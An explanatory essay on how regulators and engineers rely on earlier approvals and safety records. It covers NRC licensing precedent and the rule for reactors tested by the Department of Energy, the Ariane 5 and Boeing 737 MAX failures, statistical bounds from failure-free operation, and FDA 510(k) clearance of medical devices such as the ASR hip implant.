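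In an invented example, the operator of plant A has permission to test a backup pump every six months instead of every three. The pump draws clean water, and the operator has promised to monitor vibration. The operator of plant B requests the same interval for an identical pump that draws water from a silty estuary. The precedent is still useful because it shows what the staff examined and how they reasoned, and it directs attention to wear, which the silt could make worse. However, the finding that six months is safe depended partly on the clean water.

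Plant A's promise to monitor vibration creates another difficulty, because LIC-101 warns staff not to base an approval on a voluntary commitment, which is not legally binding. Staff may rely on one if it becomes a legal obligation or goes into a document that the plant must maintain, such as its updated safety analysis report. A reviewer who uses plant A as a precedent must therefore find where plant A recorded its monitoring and check that plant B has a corresponding requirement. Otherwise plant B could get the longer interval without one of the measures that justified it.

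The NRC also lets companies submit a method or proposal for review once, in a "topical report" that many plants can then cite. A fuel supplier might submit a way to calculate the highest temperature inside a fuel rod. Each plant that uses the method must stay within the limits and conditions in the report and in the NRC's evaluation of it. If the NRC approved the method for fuel that spends up to four years in a reactor, a plant that plans on five must justify the extra year. Citing a topical report is safer than citing another plant's amendment, because the reviewers knew that other plants would use the method and could write the limits accordingly.

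### Consistency without a duty to repeat the decision

If the staff decide not to apply a precedent that an applicant cites, LIC-101 requires them to explain why in the safety evaluation, so that the decision does not appear arbitrary or inconsistent. This is partly because the Atomic Energy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions, require the NRC to give a basis for its licensing actions. A court can overturn an action that it finds "arbitrary and capricious".

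In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a case about swearing on television, the US Supreme Court explained how this standard applies when an agency changes its policy. The agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain the change more fully if it now contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have relied on the old policy.

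This duty doesn't entitle plant B to the same answer as plant A. The NRC can refuse plant B's request by explaining that silt wears the pump's bearings and that plant A's evaluation assumed clean water. That would apply the old reasoning to new facts, so the NRC wouldn't have to say it had changed its position. It would act arbitrarily if it approved the request while ignoring the silt, or if it refused without mentioning plant A.

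If plant B also had clean water, a refusal would need more explanation. The NRC might have learned since the first approval that pumps of this type crack after four months without a test. That would be a good reason to refuse plant B, but also to review the approval for plant A, which may have planned its maintenance around the longer interval.

The NRC has separate rules to protect plants from changes of this sort. "Backfitting" means making an existing plant change its design or operation because the NRC has adopted a new requirement or interpretation. "Forward fitting" means imposing a new position as a condition for approving a plant's request. LIC-101 instructs staff to check whether a change in position counts as either and, if it does, to follow the agency's procedures. These rules give an old approval some legal weight because changing requirements brings cost and uncertainty, but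 they add nothing to the evidence that the pump is safe.

### Reactors tested by the energy and defence departments

The US Department of Energy and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) can authorise certain reactors without an NRC licence. The law firm Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026) explains that the law limits what the two departments may use reactors for. A company that wants to sell electricity from the same design still needs the NRC's approval.

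On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300 to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Section 5(d) calls for a faster approval route for reactor designs that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy has tested and that have demonstrated the ability to function safely. The NRC should review only the risks that may arise from the new application, not those the department has already addressed. Read literally, the order requires the NRC to accept part of another authority's decision, including its judgement about which risks needed no more attention.

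In its proposed rule of 2 April 2026, the NRC (2026) wrote that section 5(d) of the order "requires" the faster route. In the final rule, issued later that year, it wrote only that the section "contemplates" one.

The final rule is also less sweeping than the order. Regulations already gave applicants two ways to demonstrate that a new type of reactor can perform its safety functions. The NRC added a third, which lets them refer to information from a department's earlier authorisation. Applicants who do so must identify how that authorisation satisfies the NRC's regulations and address any changes in the design, its functions, the hazards, the site or the underlying safety assumptions. The conditions for a railway reference system, described in the previous section, lead to a similar comparison.

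The rule therefore puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who has to connect the department's evidence to each NRC requirement. The order would instead have the NRC start by treating the risks that the department had addressed as settled. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the agency said that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review". It also added a subsection clarifying that the safety standards stay the same, after some commenters worried that the rule would lower them.

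ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that the NRC received 136 submissions and that the rule takes effect 30 days after publication. Guidance for applicants took effect on 23 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and lists the requirements that applicants using an earlier authorisation need to consider in certain basic areas.

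NRC staff can also learn about a design before the application arrives. Camacho (2026), in *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*, describes guidance that lets them observe DOE and Pentagon safety reviews, ask questions and submit comments. This should help them understand why a department accepted a risk, which may be hard to reconstruct from the final documents. Taking part could also make it harder for them to stay independent, because someone who helped shape a department's review may be reluctant to find fault with it during the NRC's own review.

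### Duplicated work and different risks

The argument for relying on the departments is that repeating a sound test wastes time and money. If the Department of Energy has switched off a reactor's cooling pumps and measured how hot the fuel became, repeating the test under the same conditions would add little. Supporters of the rule, who according to FedScoop included the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, described traditional licensing as slow and expensive. They have a commercial interest in a faster route, but that is not a reason to duplicate work.

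Reviewers could also improve safety by spending the time saved on problems that nobody has examined. This matters more as the NRC loses staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. A shortage of reviewers makes relying on earlier approvals more attractive but also more likely to go wrong, because experienced reviewers are the most likely to notice that a test does not cover the new application.

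Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), two groups that campaign against nuclear power, argued that the proposed way of speeding up decisions conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act, other federal laws and the constitutional right to due process. Other commenters objected that the departments may accept different levels of risk, use different containment measures or keep important data classified. If the NRC can read the classified report but local residents can't, the public has less opportunity to find mistakes in it.

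The difference in accepted risk can be very large even when the reactor stays the same. Suppose a design has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that releases radioactive material. These figures are invented:

| | Test programme | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 1 | 50 |
| Years of operation | 2 | 40 |
| People nearby, per reactor | 20 | 5,000 |
| Chance of at least one release | 0.002% | 2% |
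| Expected number of people exposed | 0.0004 | 100 |

Commercial use multiplies the expected number of people exposed by 250,000, even though the reactor is no more likely to have an accident in any given year. The department could therefore reasonably approve the test, and the NRC could reasonably refuse the commercial project, based on the same evidence about the same reactor.

A two-year test without an accident would prove little about rare accidents, just as a short trial of driverless vehicles would. The test is valuable because engineers can measure, for example, how the fuel heats up and whether the reactor shuts itself down. An applicant can use those measurements for a commercial reactor if it has the same fuel, power and cooling.

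The order's distinction between new risks and risks already addressed is therefore harder to apply than it sounds, because the NRC has to know how a department addressed each risk before it can decide which ones it does not need to review again. A department may have addressed a leak by requiring a stronger vessel, which the commercial reactor will also have. Or it may have put the reactor in a desert and kept everyone a few kilometres away, and that protection is lost when the company builds the reactor beside a town. The department's file could list the hazard as resolved in both cases.

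*NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the proposal as a way to reduce duplicated review without reducing the NRC's oversight, with attention to site and operating factors that had not been considered before. Whether the rule achieves this will depend on how closely reviewers examine the applicants' lists of differences.

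### Approvals from other countries

Britain has debated a similar reliance on overseas regulators. The government-appointed Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, delivered its final report in November 2025. Among many other changes, it proposed that British regulators make more use of assessments by their counterparts abroad. The government accepted the taskforce's recommendations in principle.

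The argument about duplicated work applies here too, since a steel vessel is equally strong in both countries. But the regulators may be applying different legal tests. An American licence typically requires a finding of reasonable assurance that the plant will not endanger public health and safety, while British law requires the operator to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable. If an extra cooling pump would be cheap and useful, a British regulator can ask for it even if the plant is already safe enough for an American licence. The American assessment might not cover whether the pump is worth its cost, even if its risk calculations are excellent.

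Some physical differences are also easy to overlook. The American electricity grid runs at 60 hertz and the British one at 50, so an ordinary American pump motor running directly on British power would turn about a sixth more slowly. The pump would move about a sixth less water and produce about 31% less pressure. A designer would normally change the motor or the pump, but then the American test results would no longer describe the equipment in the British plant.

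A regulator may also rely on an assessment that itself relies on someone else's work. If the NRC accepted the Department of Energy's test of a fuel and a British regulator wanted to accept the NRC's assessment, the British regulator would need to trace each finding to the people who did the work and check whether any of them had considered a British site.

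## Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX: proven functions reused in a different vehicle

Manufacturers face the same problem inside their own projects. When engineers reuse a part that has served well in an earlier vehicle, they also inherit its tests, safety analyses and reputation. The European launcher Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX each reused a function that was already flying on another vehicle. Official investigators later described in detail how the reuse went wrong.

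### A rocket with its predecessor's software

The first Ariane 5 launched from French Guiana on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after its main engine started, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. According to the European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996), the heads of the agency and its French counterpart immediately set up an independent inquiry. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a unit that engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

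The unit, called the inertial reference system, uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Before launch it must align itself by finding the vertical and true north. This only works while the rocket stands still, but on Ariane 4 the alignment software kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Engineers had designed it this way more than ten years earlier, in case a countdown stopped in its last few seconds. A fresh alignment took at least 45 minutes, so keeping the existing one going could let the rocket launch within a short window. Launch crews used the feature once, in 1989.

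Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software, presumably, the board thought, because they considered it unwise to change code that worked well. This was a respectable reason, since any change to working code can introduce a fault. But the code now had to work in a different rocket, and the failure followed in six steps:

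1. Ariane 5 accelerated faster and took a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast as Ariane 4's.
2. The alignment software calculated a value related to that velocity and tried to convert it into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold a number above 32,767. The value was too large.
3. Nobody had protected this conversion against overflow. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any such error, and it did.
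4. The backup unit could not take over. It had the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason.
5. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
6. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. The aerodynamic forces pulled the boosters away from the main stage, which set off the self-destruct system.

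Shutting down a unit after an error makes sense if a component has broken, because the spare is probably healthy. The Ariane programme had designed its error handling for such random hardware failures. But a software error is present in every copy, as with the industrial controllers in the previous section.

The engineers found seven variables that could cause an overflow and protected four of them, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true for Ariane 4. To use invented figures, if the value reached at most 10,000 on an Ariane 4 flight, the limit would be more than three times as high. If the value rose in proportion to velocity, it would reach 50,000 on Ariane 5 and exceed the limit.

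The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier rigorously tested the unit in environmental conditions beyond those it expected on Ariane 5, but never with the new rocket's countdown and flight path. Such a test was possible on the ground with simulated acceleration signals, and the board concluded that it would have exposed the fault.

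The project had also planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it reasoned that the units should already count as fully qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments for this decision as valid, but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated critical equipment. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

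Everyone on the project knew that Ariane 5 would fly differently, but nobody had written down that the alignment software depended on Ariane 4's flight path. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board therefore wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limitations. It also told the project to identify the flight software's implicit assumptions about the values that equipment would supply, and to check them against the restrictions on that equipment's use. If the limit had been written down, a reviewer would only have had to compare it with the corresponding value for Ariane 5. Even a complete list of differences between the rockets would not have been enough without linking one of them to the hazard.

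### From a tanker to an airliner

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. Its new engines and other changes affected how it handled, and at high speed it risked failing the FAA's manoeuvring requirements. Boeing responded with the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes too steep. It does this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

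A version of MCAS was already flying on a military tanker based on the Boeing 767. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), this was partly why Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as "new or novel". The FAA had commissioned the review from a team of specialists at the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The team thought MCAS should have counted as novel on the 737 because it differed from the tanker's version in important ways.

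The US Air Force said in 2019 that its tanker's system compares readings from two angle-of-attack sensors. The MAX also had two, but its MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that MCAS neither compared the sensors nor limited stabiliser movement tightly enough to keep the effects of a failure within what Boeing's safety analysis assumed.

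MCAS's authority also grew during development. At first, MCAS on the MAX worked only at high speed, with the same range of values as on the tanker. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably when approaching a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover low-speed stalls. A stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, because slower air exerts less force on it, so Boeing raised the maximum movement per activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

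Boeing had analysed the effects of failures for the high-speed version of MCAS. It added the low-speed values in the next revision of the software requirements, and the FAA certified the aircraft with the revision after that. But Boeing did not update the safety assessment, because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. That decision was an equivalence argument within a single project, with the earlier MCAS as the reference system. The review team found no documented safety analysis of the later versions.

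Boeing's risk calculation also depended on where in its range of speeds and manoeuvres the aircraft was flying. To show that a hazardous MCAS failure had a probability of no more than one in ten million, Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by a one-in-a-thousand probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of that range. The system itself could therefore have a failure probability as high as one in 10,000. The team objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this purpose. A more basic problem is that a broken sensor can report a steep angle while the aircraft is flying normally, and in that case the one-in-a-thousand figure does not apply.

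### Four seconds to respond

Boeing relied mainly on the pilots to deal with an erroneous activation. It assumed they would take one second to recognise the problem and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. A pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees.

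The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and how to respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies to support it, and cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event. The three-second reaction time goes back to at least the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly.

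Boeing also assumed that several erroneous activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each. If a crew reversed only half of each 2.5-degree movement, three activations would leave the stabiliser 3.75 degrees out of position. The further out of position it is and the faster the aircraft flies, the more force a pilot needs to turn the hand wheel that moves it.

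A faulty angle-of-attack sensor also sets off other warnings, which can distract the crew from noticing that the stabiliser is moving. Boeing reused its assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews respond to such a fault, without formally validating them. The team concluded that MCAS made those assumptions invalid under certain conditions. Pilots were also unlikely to recognise an MCAS failure, because information about the system had been removed from the draft of their operating manual.

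A 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed shortly after take-off on 29 October 2018. The FAA then ordered changes to the flight manual to describe the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX also crashed shortly after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). In both crashes, preliminary information pointed to an interaction between the angle-of-attack system and MCAS.

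### Equivalent safety and changed designs

Section 21.21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets the FAA approve an aircraft that does not meet a particular airworthiness rule if other features compensate and provide "an equivalent level of safety". For example, a manufacturer that wants an emergency exit slightly narrower than the rule requires might show that a wider slide and better lighting get passengers out just as quickly. The FAA would then record an equivalent-level-of-safety finding for that exit. The same section forbids approval if any feature makes the aircraft unsafe, so an applicant cannot rely on equivalence alone.

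The FAA has other ways to handle a design that does not fit its rules well. An exemption releases the applicant from a rule, and a special condition adds a requirement where existing rules do not adequately cover a new feature. The requirements for the MAX included all three, which is typical. However, criticism of the FAA's approval of MCAS was mostly about how the agency treats changes to approved aircraft.

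The changed-product rule, section 21.101, determines which version of the safety standards applies to such a change. A manufacturer normally has to meet the latest version for the change and for everything the change affects. It may use an older version if that is adequate and one of the following is true:

- The change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part in question.
- Meeting the latest version would not materially improve safety or would be impractical.

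A type certificate is the approval of an aircraft design. Section 21.19 requires a new one if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate substantially the whole design again. The FAA approved the MAX by amending the 737's existing certificate.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed these rules in choosing the standards for the MAX. Part of the trouble was that the rules did not require anyone to reassess the angle-of-attack sensors, which were the same as on the previous 737 and unaffected by any of the changes, including MCAS. But the sensors did affect MCAS, so a false reading, already a problem on the old aircraft, could now also move the stabiliser. Members of the review team recommended that manufacturers also examine "areas affecting a change".

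This is a useful addition to any difference analysis. An engineer who lists only the parts that differ will leave out an unchanged part whose failure has become more dangerous. In the building example, one such part would be an old power supply that had run the lights and now also runs the voice alarm.

Boeing used the MAX's similarity to the previous 737 to justify some exceptions from newer standards, including the standard for cockpit alerts. It argued that differences between the two aircraft might confuse pilots. This is a legitimate safety concern for pilots who move from one to the other, and Boeing assumed that MAX pilots would have flown the older aircraft. But some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had also started directly on the MAX. Keeping the old alerts did not prevent this confusion for pilots who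 had never flown the older 737.

Many modest changes can also take a design far from what was originally approved, as happens with medical devices. Some elements of the MAX's design and certification still dated from 1967. The team noted that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support newer safety improvements. It wanted the agency to assume that a change affects the whole aircraft, including the crew, until the manufacturer shows otherwise.

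The FAA was poorly placed to notice the differences itself. Information about MCAS was scattered over several documents, many of them revised from those for the previous 737. The agency had delegated much of the approval work to a unit of about 1,500 people at Boeing and supervised them with an office of 45. The team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS. Nobody can test that belief, but the FAA did not know key details of how MCAS worked, so it could hardly assess how MCAS differed from the tanker's version.

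### Repairs to the aircraft and to the rules

The FAA (2022) lists the use of a single sensor, repeated MCAS commands and the system's authority over the stabiliser among the safety issues it had to resolve before the MAX could return to service. The revised MCAS software compares the readings from both sensors and does not activate if they differ too much. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

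In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA information about safety-critical systems and requires the agency to improve how it approves changed designs. The FAA revised its general rule on system safety assessments in August 2024. An advisory group had recommended changing the rule in 2001, and the review team had urged the agency to hurry.

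### What a clean record proves

Engineers who reuse a part often cite how long it has worked without failing. Statistics can quantify the evidence from such a record and how much of it still applies in new conditions.

Let *q* be the probability that a system fails in one use. If uses are independent, the probability of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately:

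*q* ≤ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. After 10,000 uses without a failure, the bound on the failure probability is 0.0003 per use. A system with a higher probability would fail at least once in more than 95% of trials of that length.

Nuclear engineers use this reasoning to test the software that shuts down a reactor. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) mentions the Sizewell B power station in England, where the protection system went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of one in 1,000. With no failures, 5,000 demands are just enough to support that claim at 99% confidence, which changes the 3 in the formula to 4.6.

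The bound holds only if the new uses have the same mix of conditions as the old ones. Bishop and Povyakalo worked out what happens if they do not. Divide the uses into conditions, and let condition *i* make up a share *a*ᵢ of the old uses and *b*ᵢ of the new ones. The new bound is approximately:

*q* ≤ (3/*n*) × the largest value of *b*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ

Suppose 1% of the system's 10,000 clean uses were in rain, and the company then moves the system to a place where it rains during half of all uses. The share of uses in rain rises from 0.01 to 0.5, a ratio of 50, while the ratio for dry weather is about 0.5. The bound is therefore 50 × 0.0003 = 0.015. The system may now fail as often as once in 67 uses, although it has not changed and has never failed.

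The reason is that only 100 of the 10,000 uses were in rain. On their own, those 100 uses support a bound of 3/100, or 0.03, for the failure probability in rain. Half of the new uses are in rain, so failures in rain could add up to 0.015 to the overall failure probability. The other 9,900 uses show that the system works in dry weather, but nearly all of its faults could still appear in rain. The system may be just as reliable in rain, but 100 uses are too few to show it.

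A company can restore the old bound by testing more in the condition that has become more common. In this example it would need 4,900 more clean uses in rain, bringing the total to 5,000. If it is unsure how common each condition will be, it can add tests for all of them in advance. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests, only six of which cover one rare condition. If that condition rises from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, the bound becomes up to 51 times worse. Adding 300 tests of the rare condition, a tenth of the original total, limits the increase to a factor of about 2.2.

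These calculations depend on several assumptions:

- The uses are independent, so one success does not make the next more likely.
- Somebody would have noticed every failure.
- The system is the same as before, with no software updates in between.
- The probability of failure within each condition is the same in the old setting and the new one.
- The engineer has divided the uses into the right conditions and knows how common each is.

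The last assumption is easy to overlook. Someone who compared the first Ariane 5 flight with Ariane 4's flights by weather and payload would have found nothing unusual. The relevant condition was how fast horizontal velocity built up, and only an engineer who understood the alignment software would have thought of it.

If a condition never occurred in the old uses, its old share is zero and the ratio has no finite value. The record then puts no limit on the failure rate in that condition, so the system might fail every time the condition arises. If the condition makes up a fifth of the new uses, the record cannot rule out a failure in one use out of five. Every Ariane 5 flight was in such a condition, so a thousand more successful Ariane 4 flights would have made no difference. The tanker's record also gave no evidence of what MCAS would do at low speed.

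### Replacing a system with a better one

Sometimes the system changes while the conditions stay the same. When engineers replace an old protection system at a nuclear plant, they usually think the new one is better and want to use the old one's record as evidence for it. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) asked how much confidence in the new system that belief can justify. They note that regulators already accept informal versions of this reasoning, including the French GAME principle.

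They express the belief as a probability *c* that the new system is no worse than the old. Suppose the assessor knows that the old system fails with probability *p*. With probability *c*, the new system's failure probability is at most *p*. With probability 1 − *c* the belief is mistaken, and in the worst case the new system then fails every time. The highest expected failure probability is therefore:

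*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*)

If *p* is 0.0003 and the assessor is 99% confident, this comes to about 0.0103, or 34 times the old system's failure probability. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. To keep the worst case within twice the old failure probability, the assessor would have to be about 99.97% confident, and it is difficult to see how a design review could justify that. In general, the assessor's doubt that the new system is an improvement has to be about as small as the failure probability being claimed.

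This worst case is extreme, since a day of testing would expose a new protection system that failed every time. Even a modest number of tests therefore helps a great deal. The last two columns of this table use a formula from earlier research that Littlewood and colleagues review. It is based on the least favourable assumptions consistent with the assessor's confidence and the test results.

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Before testing | After 100 clean tests | After 1,000 clean tests |
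|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.0031 | 0.00058 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.00069 | 0.00034 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.00034 | 0.00030 |
| 100% | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

An assessor who is 90% confident and sees 1,000 clean tests can claim that the new system's expected reliability is almost as high as the old one's. Without the old system's record, the same tests would support only a 95% upper bound of 0.003 on the probability of failure per test. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the old record clearly adds evidence. However, the tests must be run on the new system and represent its actual use.

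An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one still cannot claim that it is better. The last row of the table stays at 0.0003 because the new system might be exactly as reliable as the old one.

An assessor is rarely sure how reliable the old system is, and so assigns probabilities to a range of possible values. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that starting from the same probabilities for the new system, then updating them with the results of the new tests, can be too optimistic even if the new system is certainly better.

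An invented example shows why. Suppose there is an even chance that the old system fails once in 100 uses or once in 10,000. If the assessor starts from the same two possibilities for the new system, 1,000 tests without a failure practically rule out the worse one, and the expected failure probability falls to about 0.0001. But suppose the new design improved the worse possibility to one failure in 1,000 uses and left the other unchanged. The remaining faults would then be harder to find, because a system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so the assessor can't rule it out. The expected failure probability after the tests is then about 0.00036, more than three times as high, although the new system is at least as good as the old one in either case.

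These results apply to replacements that do the same job in the same environment. Littlewood and colleagues caution that evidence from similar control or protection systems in other industries may differ in significant ways. An engineer who moves a system to another industry therefore also needs the calculation for a changed mix of conditions, and has to account for doubt about whether the new system is as good as the old one and whether the old one's record is relevant.

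Later research deals with systems that change while in use. *Bootstrapping confidence* (2021), by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, is about automated vehicles and treats accidents as independent events with a constant probability. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the approach bases each stage of deployment on a cautious prediction about a limited period ahead. A company might start with ten vehicles and use their safe operation to justify running a hundred for a few months. Other researchers have extended the method to use a vehicle's safe operation before a software update as evidence that it is safe afterwards. They have to assume that the update is an improvement, and the engineers who wrote it have to supply evidence of this.

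## Medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices

Whereas Boeing amended a single type certificate for half a century, American manufacturers of medical devices move in smaller steps. They can get a separate clearance for each new model by comparing it with an earlier one, which may have been cleared the same way. US law calls the earlier device the predicate device. The procedure is called 510(k) after the section of the law that requires manufacturers to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell a new device.

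Congress created the system on 28 May 1976, when it directed the FDA to sort medical devices into three classes by how much regulatory control they need. Toothbrushes are in class I, infusion pumps in class II and the riskiest devices in class III. The manufacturer of a class III device normally needs premarket approval and must show directly that the device is safe and effective. A manufacturer that submits a 510(k) has to show only "substantial equivalence" to an earlier device, called the predicate. *The 510(k) Program* (2014), an FDA guide for manufacturers and reviewers, describes this standard as comparative.

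### From predicate to clearance

Reviewers make the comparison in a fixed order, which DiMe's *510(k) Decision Making Flowchart* reproduces:

1. Is there a valid predicate?
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, the new device is not equivalent.
3. Do they have the same technology, meaning the same materials, design, energy source and other features? If so, the FDA clears the device.
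4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If they do, the device is not equivalent.
5. If they do not, are the test methods acceptable, and do the data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate? If so, the FDA clears it.

A manufacturer whose data are insufficient at the fifth step can apply again with better data. If there is no valid predicate, or the device fails at the second or fourth step, the manufacturer needs premarket approval, unless the risk is low enough to use the "De Novo" route for new types of device.

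The predicate, the earlier device used for comparison, can be one that the FDA never reviewed. It can be a device that the FDA has cleared or moved down from class III, or one that was legally on sale before the 1976 law and does not need premarket approval. The FDA says that it relies partly on its earlier determination that the predicate is reasonably safe. For a type of device sold before 1976, that determination may go back to a decision about how to classify the type, without a review of the individual product. A predicate stays valid after its manufacturer stops selling it, unless the FDA removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. European railway law is stricter, because a reference system must still qualify for approval today.

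The second step depends on how broadly the FDA defines a use. A device's intended use is its general purpose, while its indications for use name the disease and the patients. Plates for a thigh bone broken in the middle and plates for one broken at the end have different indications but the same intended use, holding broken long bones together. The FDA contrasts this with a surgical device cleared for destroying heart tissue that a manufacturer wants to sell as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The surgeon would have to burn a maze of lines into the heart, which could damage healthy tissue and might not cure the patient. The FDA treats this as a new intended use and requires premarket approval.

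The FDA attributes only about 10% of its findings of non-equivalence to a new intended use, and says it rarely refuses a device at the fourth step.

A manufacturer may not use a "split predicate", which means taking the intended use from one device and the technology from another with a different intended use. However, it may combine predicates that share an intended use. For example, a dialysis catheter could have an outer section like one predicate's and a tip like another's.

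In an FDA example, a new knee implant has a coating that manufacturers have already used on hip implants but not on knee implants, so its predicate is a knee implant with a different coating. The hip implant can serve only as a "reference device". The manufacturer may borrow the methods used for the hip implant to test the coating's strength and its effect on tissue, if it can give a scientific reason why they apply to a knee implant. But the hip implant's clearance does not help to establish that the new knee implant is equivalent to its predicate.

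At the fifth step, the FDA asks for more evidence as the differences grow, but Congress allows it to request only the minimum needed to establish equivalence. A device can be equivalent even if some of its risks are higher than the predicate's. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications* (2018) covers how reviewers weigh benefits against risks when the technology differs.

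### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

In an artificial hip, a ball fixed to a stem in the thigh bone turns in a cup in the pelvis. In the ASR XL, made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, both the ball and cup were metal. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, used FDA documents to trace its predicates (the earlier devices it was compared with), their predicates and so on, back more than five decades. They found 95 devices, including 52 cups and 15 balls and sleeves. Surgeons had stopped using some of these devices because they performed badly.

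Metal-on-metal hips were in class III, so Congress had intended them to go through premarket approval. But the law let class III device types that dated from before 1976 use the 510(k) route until the FDA made a final decision about them. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for these decisions. As of December 2012, 19 types could still use the 510(k) route, including metal-on-metal hips.

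As the metal surfaces wore against each other, they released particles of cobalt and chromium, which could inflame the surrounding tissue and cause pain. In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that surgeons had replaced about 13% of ASR XL hips within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010.

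The comparison with all hip implants includes many that were not metal-on-metal, so it does not show whether the ASR was worse than other metal-on-metal hips. Figures for a related version, which capped the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it, suggest that the ASR was worse. According to *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty*, surgeons in Australia revised 10.9% of these capping implants within five years, compared with 4% of other capping implants.

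Ardaugh and colleagues argued that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes them as writing that the Australian registry showed a high rate after only nine months. If the true five-year rates were 13% and 3%, a trial with fewer than 150 patients in each group would probably have detected the difference. But DePuy would have had to follow those patients for five years, or recruit many more to detect it sooner.

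When the FDA later reviewed failed metal-on-metal hips, it found more wear than laboratory tests had indicated. The wear appeared to be associated with larger balls, shallower cups and loads that fell on the cup's rim. A laboratory machine that always loads the middle of the cup would not reproduce rim loading.

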